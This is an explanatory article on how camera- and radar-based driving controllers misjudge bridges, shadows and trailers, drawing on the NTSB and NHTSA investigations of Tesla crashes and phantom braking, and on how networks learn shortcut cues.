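# How Vision-Based Controllers Misperceive Their Surroundings, and How They Are Tested and Hardened

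## How a machine gets from camera image to action

A vision-based controller chooses steering, braking or movement mainly from camera images. Driver-assistance features in ordinary cars use such controllers, as do some robotaxis, drones and indoor robots. The perception part of the system turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. The machine acts on that description even when it is wrong, because it has no other information about the scene.

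The running example is a bridge. If the road runs under it, the concrete ahead is above the lane and the car should carry on, but if the road runs over it, much the same concrete is the driving surface, and the parapets show where that surface ends. Drivers seldom confuse the two because they have watched the road dip or climb for the last few hundred metres, know roughly how tall a bridge is, and can see other cars vanish beneath it. A camera supplies only a grid of colour values, and the controller must compute everything else from that grid.

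### The chain from sensor to brake

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the classical arrangement as a pipeline of modules, which engineers design separately and join through fixed interfaces. On the approach to an underpass the steps run roughly like this:

1. The sensor records an image. Each pixel registers the colour of the light and the direction it came from, but not how far it travelled.
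2. Detection marks the parts of the image that probably contain something relevant, here a grey band across the road.
3. Classification attaches a label to the band: bridge, sign gantry, truck trailer.
4. Position estimation places the band in three dimensions, at some distance ahead and some height above the road. At an underpass, this step settles whether the way is clear.
5. Tracking links the band to its counterpart in the previous image, which smooths out flicker and yields a speed.
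6. Planning takes a forecast of what other road users will do over the next few seconds and picks a path and a speed.
7. Control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking.

Many cars carry other sensors besides cameras. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a blog post by the robotaxi company Waymo, lidar (a laser scanner) supplies three-dimensional shape, cameras read signs and traffic-light colours, and radar measures velocity and works in heavy rain and fog. Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?* reports that cameras can misjudge distance and that radar cannot tell an old tire from a live animal. Sensor fusion combines several of these sources into one estimate. For example, a lidar return from the lower edge of a bridge gives that edge's height almost directly, while a camera-only system has to infer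 it.

The main advantage of the modular design, according to *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), is that an engineer can pinpoint the module that malfunctioned. If a car brakes at an underpass for no reason, the log holds a label, a distance and a height, and one of them will be wrong. The design's weakness is in the connections between modules. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers may tune perception to detection scores that have little to do with planning, and that a planner may receive simplified summaries that omit useful information. For example, a planner that receives only "obstacle, 60 metres" cannot take into account that the choice between labelling the object a truck or a bridge was close.

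### One network in place of the chain

An end-to-end model is a single network trained to map sensor data directly to actions or a planned path. Guan and colleagues trace the idea from ALVINN, an early neural network that turned road images into steering commands, to PilotNet, which learned from human demonstrations to steer a real car. Commercial use followed in 2024 with version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, that version used a single network to replace the whole stack from camera input to vehicle actuation, along with thousands of lines of rule-based code.

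Training adjusts the entire network to produce the right final action, without requiring any value inside it to represent something specific, such as the height of a bridge. When a car trained this way brakes at an underpass, the engineer has the images, the brake command and many unlabelled intermediate values. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists this lack of interpretability among the design's significant challenges, and Waymo warns of "black box failures" in pure versions of the design.

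End-to-end systems vary widely in how much an engineer can still inspect. Guan and colleagues complain that "end-to-end" has become an overloaded term, since many systems under that name still produce object lists or maps of occupied space and merely train them jointly to improve the final plan. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid in which training signals flow through the whole model, but the model also outputs explicit objects and road layout, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed path. Waymo competes with Tesla, so it has a commercial reason to stress the difference between their systems. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the usual contrast between the two companies is at least greatly exaggerated.

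In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) added a layer to an experimental learned planner in a test car from the robotaxi company Motional. The layer forces the planner's decisions through concepts with plain names, such as "approaching stopped vehicle". The car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety operator blamed the cone. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, recounts that the team removed the cone and the car still stopped. The concept display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

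In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist every time, but the planner had chosen a path that would have ended in a collision, and an emergency-braking backup stopped the car, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. Tomov, who works at Motional, adds that the vehicle detected the cyclist but the planner did not base its decision on the detection. Good behaviour on the road is therefore rather weak evidence that the planner correctly took its surroundings into account.

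### The closed loop

Whichever design a car uses, each action changes what its sensors see next. This arrangement is a closed loop. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, express it as a set of functions. In slightly different letters, and with perception split off from planning, it reads:

o = g(x, e)

x̂ = h(o)

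u = p(x̂) = p(h(o))

x′ = f(x, u)

Here x is the true state of the vehicle, meaning its position, heading and speed. The environment e is everything outside the vehicle, such as the bridge, the weather and the time of day. The function g represents the camera and the physics of light, and produces the image o. Nobody can write a formula for g for real scenes, so researchers use a simulator that renders the image for any x and e they choose. Perception is h, and it produces x̂, an estimate of whatever matters for the task. Planning and control together form p, which produces the action u. The function f describes how the vehicle moves and gives its state a moment later, x′. This then becomes the new x in the first line.

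In an end-to-end model h and p merge into one function of the image, and there may be no x̂ to read. The environment appears only in the first line. Fog does not push a car sideways; it alters o, and if the car swerves, the error came in through h. (Ice would act on f as well, which this simple form leaves out.)

Chakraborty and Bansal apply the scheme to a simulated Cessna that rolls along a runway at 5 metres per second. A network looks at the view from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's offset d from the centreline, in metres, and its heading error θ, in degrees. The steering law is

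u = tan(−0.74 d̂ − 0.44 θ̂)

where u is the rate of turn and the hats mark estimates. The further off the aircraft appears to be, and the more it appears to point outward, the harder it turns back. At 10 metres from the centreline it leaves the runway.

The same perception error can leave the aircraft on the runway from one starting state and send it off from another. Suppose the network always places the aircraft 4 metres too far to the left. If the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, it drifts right until the estimate reads zero and settles 4 metres right of the centreline, still 6 metres from the edge. If it instead starts 9 metres to the right with its nose 15 degrees outward, a correct reading gives the bracket in the steering law an initial value of −13.3, and the aircraft turns back at about 9.9 metres, just inside the edge. With the 4-metre error, the bracket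 starts at −10.3, the turn is weaker, and the aircraft runs off. These figures are calculated from the published law, taking the bracket in degrees and u in radians per second, and are not measurements.

The network in the simulator behaved worse than this example because its errors also depended on the state. When the camera was near the runway's edge and pointed away from the centreline, it had little runway in view, and the estimates were worst where there was the least room for error. The consequences of an error also depend on speed. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) observe in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* that a vision error that is harmless to a stationary robot could be catastrophic for a fast drone. A perception score averaged over many images doesn't show how errors vary with the state or how their consequences vary with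 speed.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The training distribution is the range and frequency of situations in the data a model learned from. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those situations, in appearance or in meaning. "Unlike" is imprecise, and Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no generally agreed precise definition of out-of-distribution data.

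In a restricted setting one can at least measure it. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, treat learned perception as a noisy sensor whose output equals the true quantity plus an error. They prove that the error at a new state is no larger than

(error at a nearby training state) + S × (distance to that state)

where S bounds how steeply the error can change around the training states. The guarantee holds only within a fixed radius of those states, and engineers have to estimate S by dense sampling. In its basic form it also assumes that the same state always produces the same image, which fog or a dirty lens would break.

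Fog, nightfall and a new camera are changes in appearance, meaning that the pixels differ but the scene calls for the same response. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. Such a change does not always make the controller perform worse. In Chakraborty and Bansal's simulations, darkness hid the centreline from the network at one starting point, and the aircraft left the runway. At another, darkness hid a side marking that had misled the network by day, and the aircraft stayed on the runway.

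An object can look familiar but have a different meaning from usual. If a truck is carrying a traffic light to a building site, a detector that reports a traffic light is correct. But the light controls no junction, so a car that obeys it has made a semantic error, which means it has detected an object correctly but misjudged what the object means for the task. Waymo's 2025 post describes a related case, in which a vehicle is burning beside lanes that are physically clear. A map of free space shows those lanes as open, but the sensible choice is to take another route.

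The truck is visible in the image, so a model could in principle learn the right response from examples, but there are few. Sinha and colleagues note more generally that a model may fail on rare inputs even when the world has not changed since training, because a finite dataset hardly contains them.

### False positives, false negatives and the threshold

A false positive is a report of a hazard that is not there. If a perception system mistakes a bridge deck for a truck across the lane, the car may brake with no hazard in its path, which is called phantom braking. A false negative is a failure to detect a real hazard. Popular Science describes dashcam footage of a Tesla that hit a deer standing in the road without braking. The driver said Full Self-Driving was on. Sayan Mitra, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, suggested that the grey deer may not have stood out enough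 from the grey pavement for the network to detect it, though he was interpreting the footage as an outsider.

Detectors usually produce a score, and a threshold determines which scores count as hazards. For example, a car might encounter ten stopped trucks and ten bridge decks. Nine trucks score above 0.5, and the tenth, in poor light, scores 0.4. Two decks score above 0.5, and five, including those two, score above 0.3. With the threshold at 0.5, the car misses one truck and brakes for two decks. At 0.3, it misses no trucks but brakes for five decks. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a detector that separates trucks from decks better.

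The trade-off between catching phantoms and keeping real objects gets worse when phantoms are rare. The DeepLearning.AI article *Phantom Menace* reports on a system for telling projected images from real objects, which caught 97.6 percent of the phantoms and mislabelled 2 percent of the real objects. If 100 objects in a million were phantoms, the system would catch about 98 of them and reject about 20,000 real objects. Tracking objects across frames can reduce the harm, since one bad frame need not trigger the brakes, but it helps much less when errors repeat, as they can when successive images of the same bridge look very much alike.

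Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Chakraborty and colleagues built a run-time monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the main system can be trusted. They favoured recall, the share of real failures the monitor catches, even though this meant more false alarms. That suits an aircraft that can slow down on an empty runway, but on a busy highway a false alarm can also hurt people. In Mitra's example, a car that brakes hard for a foam cooler that has fallen off a truck may be hit by a tailgater and start a pile-up.

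### Kinds of misperception

To explain false positives and false negatives rather than just count them, it helps to ask which part of the description was wrong. The bridge, traffic-light and pedestrian entries below are hypothetical, and the cases from Chakraborty and Bansal come from simulation.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong height or depth | The estimate puts an object, or a gap, in the wrong place or at the wrong size | A bridge deck above the lane registers as standing in it; a robot heads for a gap between chair and table that is too narrow for it (Chakraborty and Bansal) |
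| Wrong category | The label is false | A network reads a runway side marking as the centreline (Chakraborty and Bansal) |
| Wrong meaning | The label is right, but its significance for the task is not | A car obeys a traffic light that a truck is carrying |
| Wrong history | Tracking loses an object or links it to the wrong one | A pedestrian passes behind a bridge pillar and comes back as a new object with no known speed |
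| Unnoticed loss of sight | The image no longer holds the needed information, yet an estimate still comes out | The centreline is too dark to make out at night, and the aircraft steers on a bad estimate (Chakraborty and Bansal) |

One event can fall under two headings. If a car mistakes a deck for a trailer at road level, it has both the label and the height wrong. In a modular car, an investigator would be able to see from the log which error came first. With an end-to-end model, the investigator may have to guess the heading from the car's behaviour, and such a guess can be wrong, as it was when the operator blamed the traffic cone.

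## Overpass, sign or obstacle: errors about height and depth

A car approaching an underpass has to work out how high the concrete ahead is above the road while it still has room to stop. At 69 mph it covers 100 metres in a little over three seconds, and hard braking from that speed takes about 70 metres. *Height estimation for automotive MIMO radar with group-sparse reconstruction* (Simoni, Mateos-Núñez and colleagues, 2019) puts the distance at which a fast car must make such decisions at more than 80 metres. At that range, radar and a single forward camera both measure height poorly, for different reasons.

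### Why radar confuses a bridge with a stopped truck

A radar emits radio waves and times the echo to measure distance. It also measures the shift in the echo's frequency (the Doppler effect), which gives the speed at which the car and the object approach each other. A steel or concrete bridge returns a strong echo, and because the bridge is stationary, the measured speed equals the car's own. The same is true of a stopped truck, sign gantries, guard rails and manhole covers, so the radar can use speed to tell moving traffic from stationary objects, but not to tell a bridge from an obstacle.

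Height could. Put the radar 0.5 metres above the road and the underside of the bridge at 5 metres. At a range of 100 metres the bridge then appears at an elevation angle of

arctan((5 − 0.5) / 100) ≈ 2.6 degrees

while the bumper of a stopped car, at the height of the sensor, appears at zero. At 200 metres the angle to the bridge is only 1.3 degrees, and at 50 metres, when a fast car can no longer stop, it is 5.1.

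A radar needs a tall antenna to tell such directions apart. By a common rule of thumb, it can separate two echoes if the angle between them, in radians, exceeds the wavelength divided by the antenna's height. Car radars mostly work near 77 GHz, where the wavelength is 3.9 millimetres, so separating echoes 2.6 degrees apart requires an antenna nearly 9 centimetres tall. Designers tend to use the available space for width instead, because the radar has to detect which lane a vehicle is in. Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*, write that because automotive radars have a small vertical opening angle, they struggle to distinguish something a car can drive under from something it will hit.

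Even a perfect angle measurement would not show how high an object is above the road beneath it, because the angle is relative to the car. If the road ahead climbs at 4.5 percent, as it might on the approach to an overpass, a stopped car 100 metres away sits 4.5 metres higher than the radar and appears at the same 2.6 degrees as the bridge. Braking and acceleration also tilt the car, which shifts every measured angle.

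Scholtes and Eckstein cite a driving campaign by comma.ai, a maker of driver-assistance software, that looked for cases where the car braked automatically in an emergency response and the human driver had not intervened. Overhead structures triggered two of the ten events. Ten events are too few to estimate a rate, but cars on real roads do mistake overhead structures for obstacles. The same review cites a survey in which Tesla customers reported phantom braking at overhead structures, and an international standard that includes a metal bridge in its test plan for perception systems.

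### Reading height from the road's reflection

A radar with poor vertical resolution can still recover height if the car keeps moving. Part of the signal travels straight to the target and part bounces off the road on the way, and the two parts interfere. In *FMCW Radar Height Estimation of Moving Vehicles by Analyzing Multipath Reflections*, Kohnert, Vogt and Stolle (2023) apply this to roadside radars that have to tell trucks from cars, and credit earlier researchers with using a similar effect to tell bridges from stationary vehicles.

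If the sensor is at height s, the target at height t and the range is d, the route over the road is longer than the direct one by about

2 × s × t / d

The approximation holds when the range is much greater than either height. At a shallow angle, smooth asphalt acts almost like a metal plate and turns the wave upside down. The two routes therefore cancel whenever the extra length is a whole number of wavelengths, and the echo fades. As the car approaches, d shrinks, the extra length grows, and the echo fades and recovers again and again. With wavelength λ, the number of fades between a far range d₁ and a near range d₂ is about

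(2 × s × t / λ) × (1/d₂ − 1/d₁)

A high target fades often and a low one seldom. For a radar at 0.5 metres and an approach from 100 to 50 metres, the formula gives the following:

| Target | Height | Extra path at 100 m | Extra path at 50 m | Fades on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper of a stopped car | 0.5 m | 5 mm | 10 mm | about 1 |
| Lower edge of a truck trailer | 1.1 m | 11 mm | 22 mm | about 3 |
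| Underside of a bridge | 5 m | 50 mm | 100 mm | about 13 |

The radar only records how strong the echo is at each distance. Software then counts the cycles in that strength, usually with a Fourier transform, which finds the dominant frequency in a signal, so the radar does not have to resolve any vertical angle.

Kohnert and colleagues tested the idea in a simplified form. They mounted a radar at 1.3 metres in the back of a car and drove away from a metal corner reflector on a pole, which they set at heights from 0 to 2.5 metres. With data from 80 to 160 metres away, the height estimates were off by 20 to 30 centimetres, which is accurate enough to distinguish a bridge from a car's bumper, and higher reflectors consistently gave higher readings. However, a corner reflector is about the easiest target for a radar because it appears as a single bright point, and the car moved at only 2.8 metres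 per second.

The formula fits bridges less well because it holds only if one reflector dominates, and a deck has girders, joints and railings at several heights, each fading at its own rate. Simoni and colleagues point out that a second reflector changes the relationship between frequency and height altogether. They also note that low, distant objects go through less than one full cycle. Between 150 and 100 metres, where a fast car should ideally decide, the bumper in the table completes less than half a cycle and the bridge a little over four. The system can then recognise a bridge fairly well by its many fades, but it is harder to confirm that something lies low on the road.

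The formula also assumes a flat road, but the road to an underpass usually dips. Scholtes and Eckstein report that dips focus the radar signal and crests defocus it, which changes the echo's strength for reasons unrelated to the target's height. Guard rails create more reflected paths, whose effect Kohnert and colleagues left for later work. The method also fails if the radar measures distance finely enough to separate the direct echo from the reflected ones, because they no longer overlap and there is no fading to count. For the bridge at 50 metres, that happens once the radar can distinguish echoes about 20 centimetres apart in range.

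Simoni and colleagues propose comparing the phase of the echo across several antennas and combining measurements from many points along the approach. This works better for small, distant objects, but they showed it only in simulation. Their version also needs a flat road to combine the measurements.

### How one camera judges distance

A camera has fine angular resolution, so it can easily distinguish objects 2.6 degrees apart. It is poor at measuring distance, because everything along one line of sight lands on the same pixel.

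A perception network that misjudges the distance to an overpass also misjudges its height. Suppose a camera 1.4 metres above the road sees the lower edge of a bridge deck that is 5 metres high and 100 metres away. The line of sight rises 3.6 centimetres for every metre forward, so it is 1.8 metres above the road at 10 metres and 2.8 metres at 40 metres. If the network estimates that the edge is 40 metres away, it will also put the edge at 2.8 metres high, and the bridge will appear too low for a tall van that could safely pass under it.

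A single camera can recover distance from three main geometric cues. The first is familiar size, since a truck of known width looks half as wide at twice the distance. The second is the point where an object meets the road. On a flat road, the object's distance equals the camera's height divided by the tangent of that point's angle below the horizon. The third is motion, since nearby things grow and shift faster between frames than distant ones. A trained network learns whatever combination of cues predicts the distances in its training data, without being instructed to apply any of these rules.

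Slopes cause large errors in distances estimated from the contact point, where an object touches the road. For a camera 1.4 metres above the road, the contact point of an object 60 metres away lies only 1.3 degrees below the horizon. If the road ahead or the car itself tilts by half a degree, the formula returns about 44 or 96 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. For a car still on level ground, objects on the descent to an underpass look too close, and objects on the climb to an overpass look too far away. An overpass deck doesn't touch the lane below it, so the car can't use this cue to locate the deck.

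Featureless surfaces weaken the motion cue. To measure how a surface moves, software has to find the same point in successive images, and a plain concrete wall or the white side of a trailer offers such points only along its edges. Based on motion alone, the area inside those edges could be at almost any depth. Motion is also hard to measure at long range. A car at highway speed takes about a tenth of a second to close from 100 to 97 metres behind a stationary truck. In that time, a truck 2.5 metres wide grows in the image by about 0.04 degrees, or roughly one pixel on a camera that spreads 1,280 pixels over 60 degrees.

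Shadows can also mislead a network. On a sunny day, a bridge casts a dark band across the road, with a sharp edge that resembles the bottom of a solid object. The contact-point cue may then give an accurate distance to an object that does not exist. The band moves between frames exactly as the road surface does, which should expose the error, but dark asphalt may show too little texture for the network to detect this motion. The geometry permits these errors, but a network's training determines which ones it makes, and only tests on that network can reveal them.

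### Williston and Delray Beach

If a car's radar reacts to bridges and its camera reacts to shadows, requiring both to agree before the car brakes removes false positives but adds false negatives. In an example with invented rates, the radar wrongly flags 10 of 100 bridges and the camera 5. If their errors are unrelated, both wrongly flag the same bridge only once in 200. But if the radar correctly flags 70 of 100 trailers parked across the road and the camera 60, both flag only 42, and the car drives into the other 58.

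Tesla's cars used such a rule when two of them drove under crossing trailers in Florida. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both crashes. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a Model S was travelling at 74 mph near Williston on the afternoon of 7 May 2016, with Tesla's driver-assistance package, Autopilot, switched on. A truck turned left across its path, and the car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver.

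The car's data held no record that the automation had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. Collision warning and emergency braking were switched on but did not activate. NTSB investigators recovered images from the car's camera, but these came from an earlier, unrelated event, so they do not show how the trailer appeared on camera in the last seconds before the crash.

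The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, examined the design in its *ODI Resume* (2017). Automatic braking required the radar and camera to agree, and neither was suited to detecting this truck. The camera's classifier relied on a large set of images of the rear ends of vehicles, so the side of a trailer was not a valid target. The radar was designed for targets moving in the same direction as the car. NHTSA adds that the classification software in Tesla's cars and comparable ones was designed to avoid braking for false positives.

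NHTSA surveyed a dozen other manufacturers and several major suppliers, and none said that its emergency braking, through the 2016 model year, was designed for crossing traffic. In track tests, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to an artificial vehicle that crossed its path. An industry project had reported in 2011 that braking for crossing traffic was hard to balance against more false activations. NHTSA found no defect and closed the case.

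Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave a more specific explanation in public after the crash, saying that the radar filters out what looks like an overhead sign. This is physically plausible, because a truck crossing at a right angle has almost no speed towards or away from the car. Its trailer therefore closes at the car's own speed, as a gantry would, and has open space underneath it. The data that the NTSB published establish that the system did not detect the truck, but not whether the radar detected the trailer and rejected it as a sign. Tesla also blamed the poor contrast of a white trailer against a bright sky, which would affect the camera rather than the radar.

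NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes the second crash, in which a Model 3 struck a trailer near Delray Beach at 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019. This was just before the start of civil twilight, so bright sky cannot explain the crash. The car was travelling at 69 mph, and the truck crossed in front of it at about 11 mph. The trailer's lower edge was 3.6 feet (1.1 metres) above the road and carried red-and-white reflective tape. The car again passed underneath, and the driver died.

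This time the investigators had video from the car, and Tesla told them more about what the system had detected. The vision system did not consistently detect and track the truck as an object or a threat, and no camera detection ever matched the radar data. The brakes could not activate because the system required the camera and radar to agree. Tesla also told the NTSB that its emergency braking was not designed to handle crossing traffic or prevent crashes at high speed.

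The NTSB attributed both crashes to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention from overreliance on automation. It listed Tesla's design, which permitted that inattention, as a contributing factor, but did not include this failure of perception in either statement of probable cause. For Delray Beach, it also faulted Tesla for allowing Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, outside the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA for having no method to check such limits. NHTSA's reconstruction of the Williston crash found that the truck should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds. The designers of both systems had accepted false negatives on the assumption that a person would catch them.

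### Tesla removes the radar

In mid-2021 Tesla began shipping cars without radar. Andrej Karpathy, then its head of artificial intelligence, defended the decision in a conference talk that June. *Watch Tesla Vision Development Explained By Company's AI Guru* (Yoney, 2021) paraphrases him as saying that radar usually measures distance and speed well, but that its poor vertical resolution can cause false readings at a manhole cover or an overpass. Yoney suggests that these readings may be why cars brake suddenly for no apparent reason.

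Karpathy argued roughly that when the radar reports a stationary object under a bridge and the camera reports a clear road, the software has to rely on one of them. If the camera is right in nearly every such case, he reasoned, the radar contributes little except false slowdowns. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) quotes him as saying that the radar was "starting to contribute noise", while the vision system had become a hundred times better. Yoney also reports a similar tweet by Musk, which said that vision has much more precision and Tesla should concentrate on it.

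All of this depends on whether a network can recover depth from images alone. Karpathy answered with an "unequivocal yes". He pointed out that people drive by sight, and he described a training set of one million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects, each with its depth and speed. Radar helped to produce those labels. According to TechTalks, Tesla used radar data offline, when software can look both forwards and backwards through a video, to check the network's estimates. Engineers also searched for cases where camera and radar disagreed and added them to the training data, along with special situations such as tunnel entrances and exits.

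This is a company's account of its own product. Karpathy showed examples in which the new network did better than the older combination with radar, but examples chosen by the manufacturer can't show how often the new system brakes unnecessarily across a whole fleet. The argument is also incomplete, because a sensor that is worse on average can still be useful if it is right in cases where the better one fails, such as a featureless trailer at night, although having both did not help at Delray Beach. Yoney notes that the first cars without radar temporarily lacked working emergency braking and collision warning.

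If radar had been the main source of false slowdowns, they should have become rarer once it was gone.

### Phantom braking and investigation PE22002

Complaints to NHTSA about Teslas braking under cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving began to rise in November 2021. The number of reports grew from 99 at the end of that year to 314 by 16 February 2022, when the agency opened investigation PE22002 into some 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The alleged defect did not involve automatic emergency braking, the separate system that comma.ai's campaign examined.

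NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, lists 1,182 owner complaints to the agency and 25,731 incidents from Tesla's records, for a total of 25,900 without duplicates. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no collisions.

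Losing 10 mph over three seconds is gentle braking, about 1.5 metres per second squared, but losing 20 mph in one second is close to an emergency stop. The main danger is a rear-end collision. If a following driver brakes in the same way but 1.5 seconds later, the gap between the cars shrinks by the speed lost times the delay, or about 13 metres for a 20 mph loss. A driver who keeps a normal distance has that much room, but a tailgater may not. NHTSA concluded that the events did not shorten the gap enough to lead to a collision and described the demonstrated hazard as low.

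The agency did not name a cause, but its closing document has two pieces of evidence that the camera may have caused the braking. Tesla's data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with the transition" from radar and vision to vision alone. Many complaints also mentioned sunny weather with shadows on the road, as one would expect if a single-camera system mistook shadows for objects. Neither is conclusive. Drivers cover many miles in sunshine, so to know whether shadows raise the risk, one would need to know how often cars crossed similar shadows without braking.

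The complaint counts also do not measure braking directly. NHTSA observes that complaints rose around recalls, press coverage and the opening of the investigation. Tesla issued two software updates in February and March 2022 that targeted unexpected deceleration, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first part of 2026. The updates may well have worked, but owners may also have grown used to the behaviour or stopped reporting it. The agency closed the case without requiring anything of Tesla and stated that the closure is not a finding that no defect exists.

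The record undermines the simple version of Karpathy's argument. Radar was known to cause braking at bridges, and removing it eliminated that cause. Yet the cars kept slowing when nothing was in the way, and complaints surged within months of the change. The new system probably had false positives of its own, though the publicity makes it hard to say how many.

### Two cars that stopped on freeways

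The investigated cars slowed and then drove on. Two months after the case closed, press reports described two Teslas that had stopped completely. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a pickup truck hit a stationary 2020 Model 3 from behind on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona, shortly after 3 a.m. on 31 October 2025. The Tesla's driver died at the scene. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes a similar death on 6 October 2025, after another 2020 Model 3 stopped in the centre eastbound lane of Interstate 4 in Florida at about 9:25 p.m.

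Manufacturers have to report crashes to NHTSA if a driver-assistance system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. Electrek, the outlet Lambert writes for, matched both crashes to redacted reports that Tesla had filed under this rule. The Mesa report lists the system as "Verified Engaged" and the car as stopped at 0 mph, in clear weather with no unusual road conditions. If the match is correct, Tesla's own filing shows that the driver-assistance system had been in use and that the car was stopped in a live lane.

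The reason the car stopped has not been established. Phantom braking may have continued to a standstill, or the car may have stopped under a safety routine that the NTSB described after Williston. In that routine, Autopilot slows to a full stop in its lane and turns on the hazard lights if the driver ignores repeated warnings to hold the steering wheel. The NTSB expected this to happen mainly when a driver was incapacitated or completely unresponsive, and both crashes happened at night. Its description applies to the 2016 software, which may differ from what these cars ran. A mechanical fault or the driver's own braking could also leave a car stopped in the lane. Investigators would need the vehicle's log, and ideally the camera images from before it stopped, to choose between these explanations.

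The deaths are consistent with NHTSA's statement that it had identified no collisions, because both cars were 2020 models, built before Tesla dropped the radar and outside the group the agency investigated. But the deaths do show what a false stop could lead to on a freeway at night. A car that loses 15 mph and recovers frightens the driver behind, but a car that stops completely leaves that driver approaching a stationary obstacle at full speed, as the two Teslas in Florida did.

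### The right position on the wrong level

A car whose camera reads the scene correctly can also choose the wrong speed if it matches itself to the wrong road on the map. In 2016, Autopilot used a digital map from the company HERE to classify roads, and the NTSB report shows that the speed it allowed varied with the type of road. On State Road 24, which has no centre divider, it limited the Williston driver to 5 mph above the speed limit. A few minutes later, on the divided US-27A, it would have let him set a cruising speed of up to 90 mph. Where it could not detect a speed limit, it capped cruise control at 45 mph.

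Stacked roads make such a match unreliable. A satellite receiver calculates its latitude, longitude and height from signal travel times. Height is usually the least accurate of the three because all the usable satellites are above the receiver. Many navigation maps also store roads as flat lines, so there is no road height to compare with the measured one. Where an elevated expressway runs directly above a street, both have the same coordinates and heading, so software that looks for the nearest road in the direction of travel finds two equally good candidates.

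Suppose the expressway has a speed limit of 65 mph and the undivided street below it has a limit of 35 mph. If a car on the expressway is matched to the street, the 2016 rule would cap its speed at 40 mph. The car would slow by 25 mph among faster traffic, and its occupants would find this hard to distinguish from phantom braking at a shadow, even though the camera had made no mistake. If a car on the street is matched to the expressway, the cap would not apply, and the car would travel at 65 mph if the driver had left the cruise control at that speed. The roads are invented, but the speed rules come from the NTSB's report.

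The car can use other clues to tell which level it is on. Its software can record that it took an up-ramp, a pressure sensor can register the climb, and good satellite reception suggests the upper road because a solid deck overhead blocks much of the signal. Most of these clues appear at the ramp, however. If the software chooses the wrong road there, the two roads may run together for miles. The position data won't correct the error until they separate, though the camera can correct it sooner by reading a speed-limit sign.

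## Learned shortcuts and unfamiliar views

A network may confuse a bridge with a trailer even when the image contains enough information to tell them apart, because it learned to rely on something else in the picture. Training favours whatever tends to accompany the correct answer, as it does with the cues for distance. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.

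### Why training rewards a shortcut

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each input affects the result, to reduce the average error over all the training examples. Suppose a network must decide whether a grey band across the road is a bridge deck or the side of a trailer. One of the two cues it can use is shape, since a deck continues past both edges of the road and a trailer has ends and wheels. Glare and distance sometimes hide the ends, so this cue is right 90 percent of the time, wherever the car drives.

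The other cue is the background. In the region where the company collected its data, nearly all bridges stand between concrete side walls and nearly all crossing trailers appear at open junctions, so using the walls to tell a bridge from a trailer works 98 percent of the time. In a new city, where many streets run between walls and many bridges cross open ground, the same cue works only 30 percent of the time.

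| Cue | Errors per 1,000 training images | Errors per 1,000 test images, same region | Errors per 1,000 images, new city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100 | about 100 | about 100 |
| Background | 20 | about 20 | about 700 |

Engineers usually hold back part of their data for testing. Because these test images come from the same region as the training images, a network that relies on the background can score 98 percent, outperform one that relies on shape, and be chosen for use in the car.

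Using both cues doesn't help the network here. If bridges and trailers are equally common and the two cues err independently, the cues disagree in 11.6 percent of the training images, and the background is right in 84 percent of those disagreements. The best policy is therefore to follow the background every time, which gives 98 percent accuracy, the same as if the network had no access to shape. In the new city, the cues disagree in 66 percent of images, and the background is right in fewer than 5 percent of those.

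Adding a few images from the new city would not change the outcome either. If a share p of the training images comes from there, the background cue is right in 98 − 68p percent of them, which stays above 90 until p reaches about 12 percent. (A large enough network might learn to use walls in one city and shape in the other, but it would then have the same problem in a third.)

### The road follower that steered by the grass

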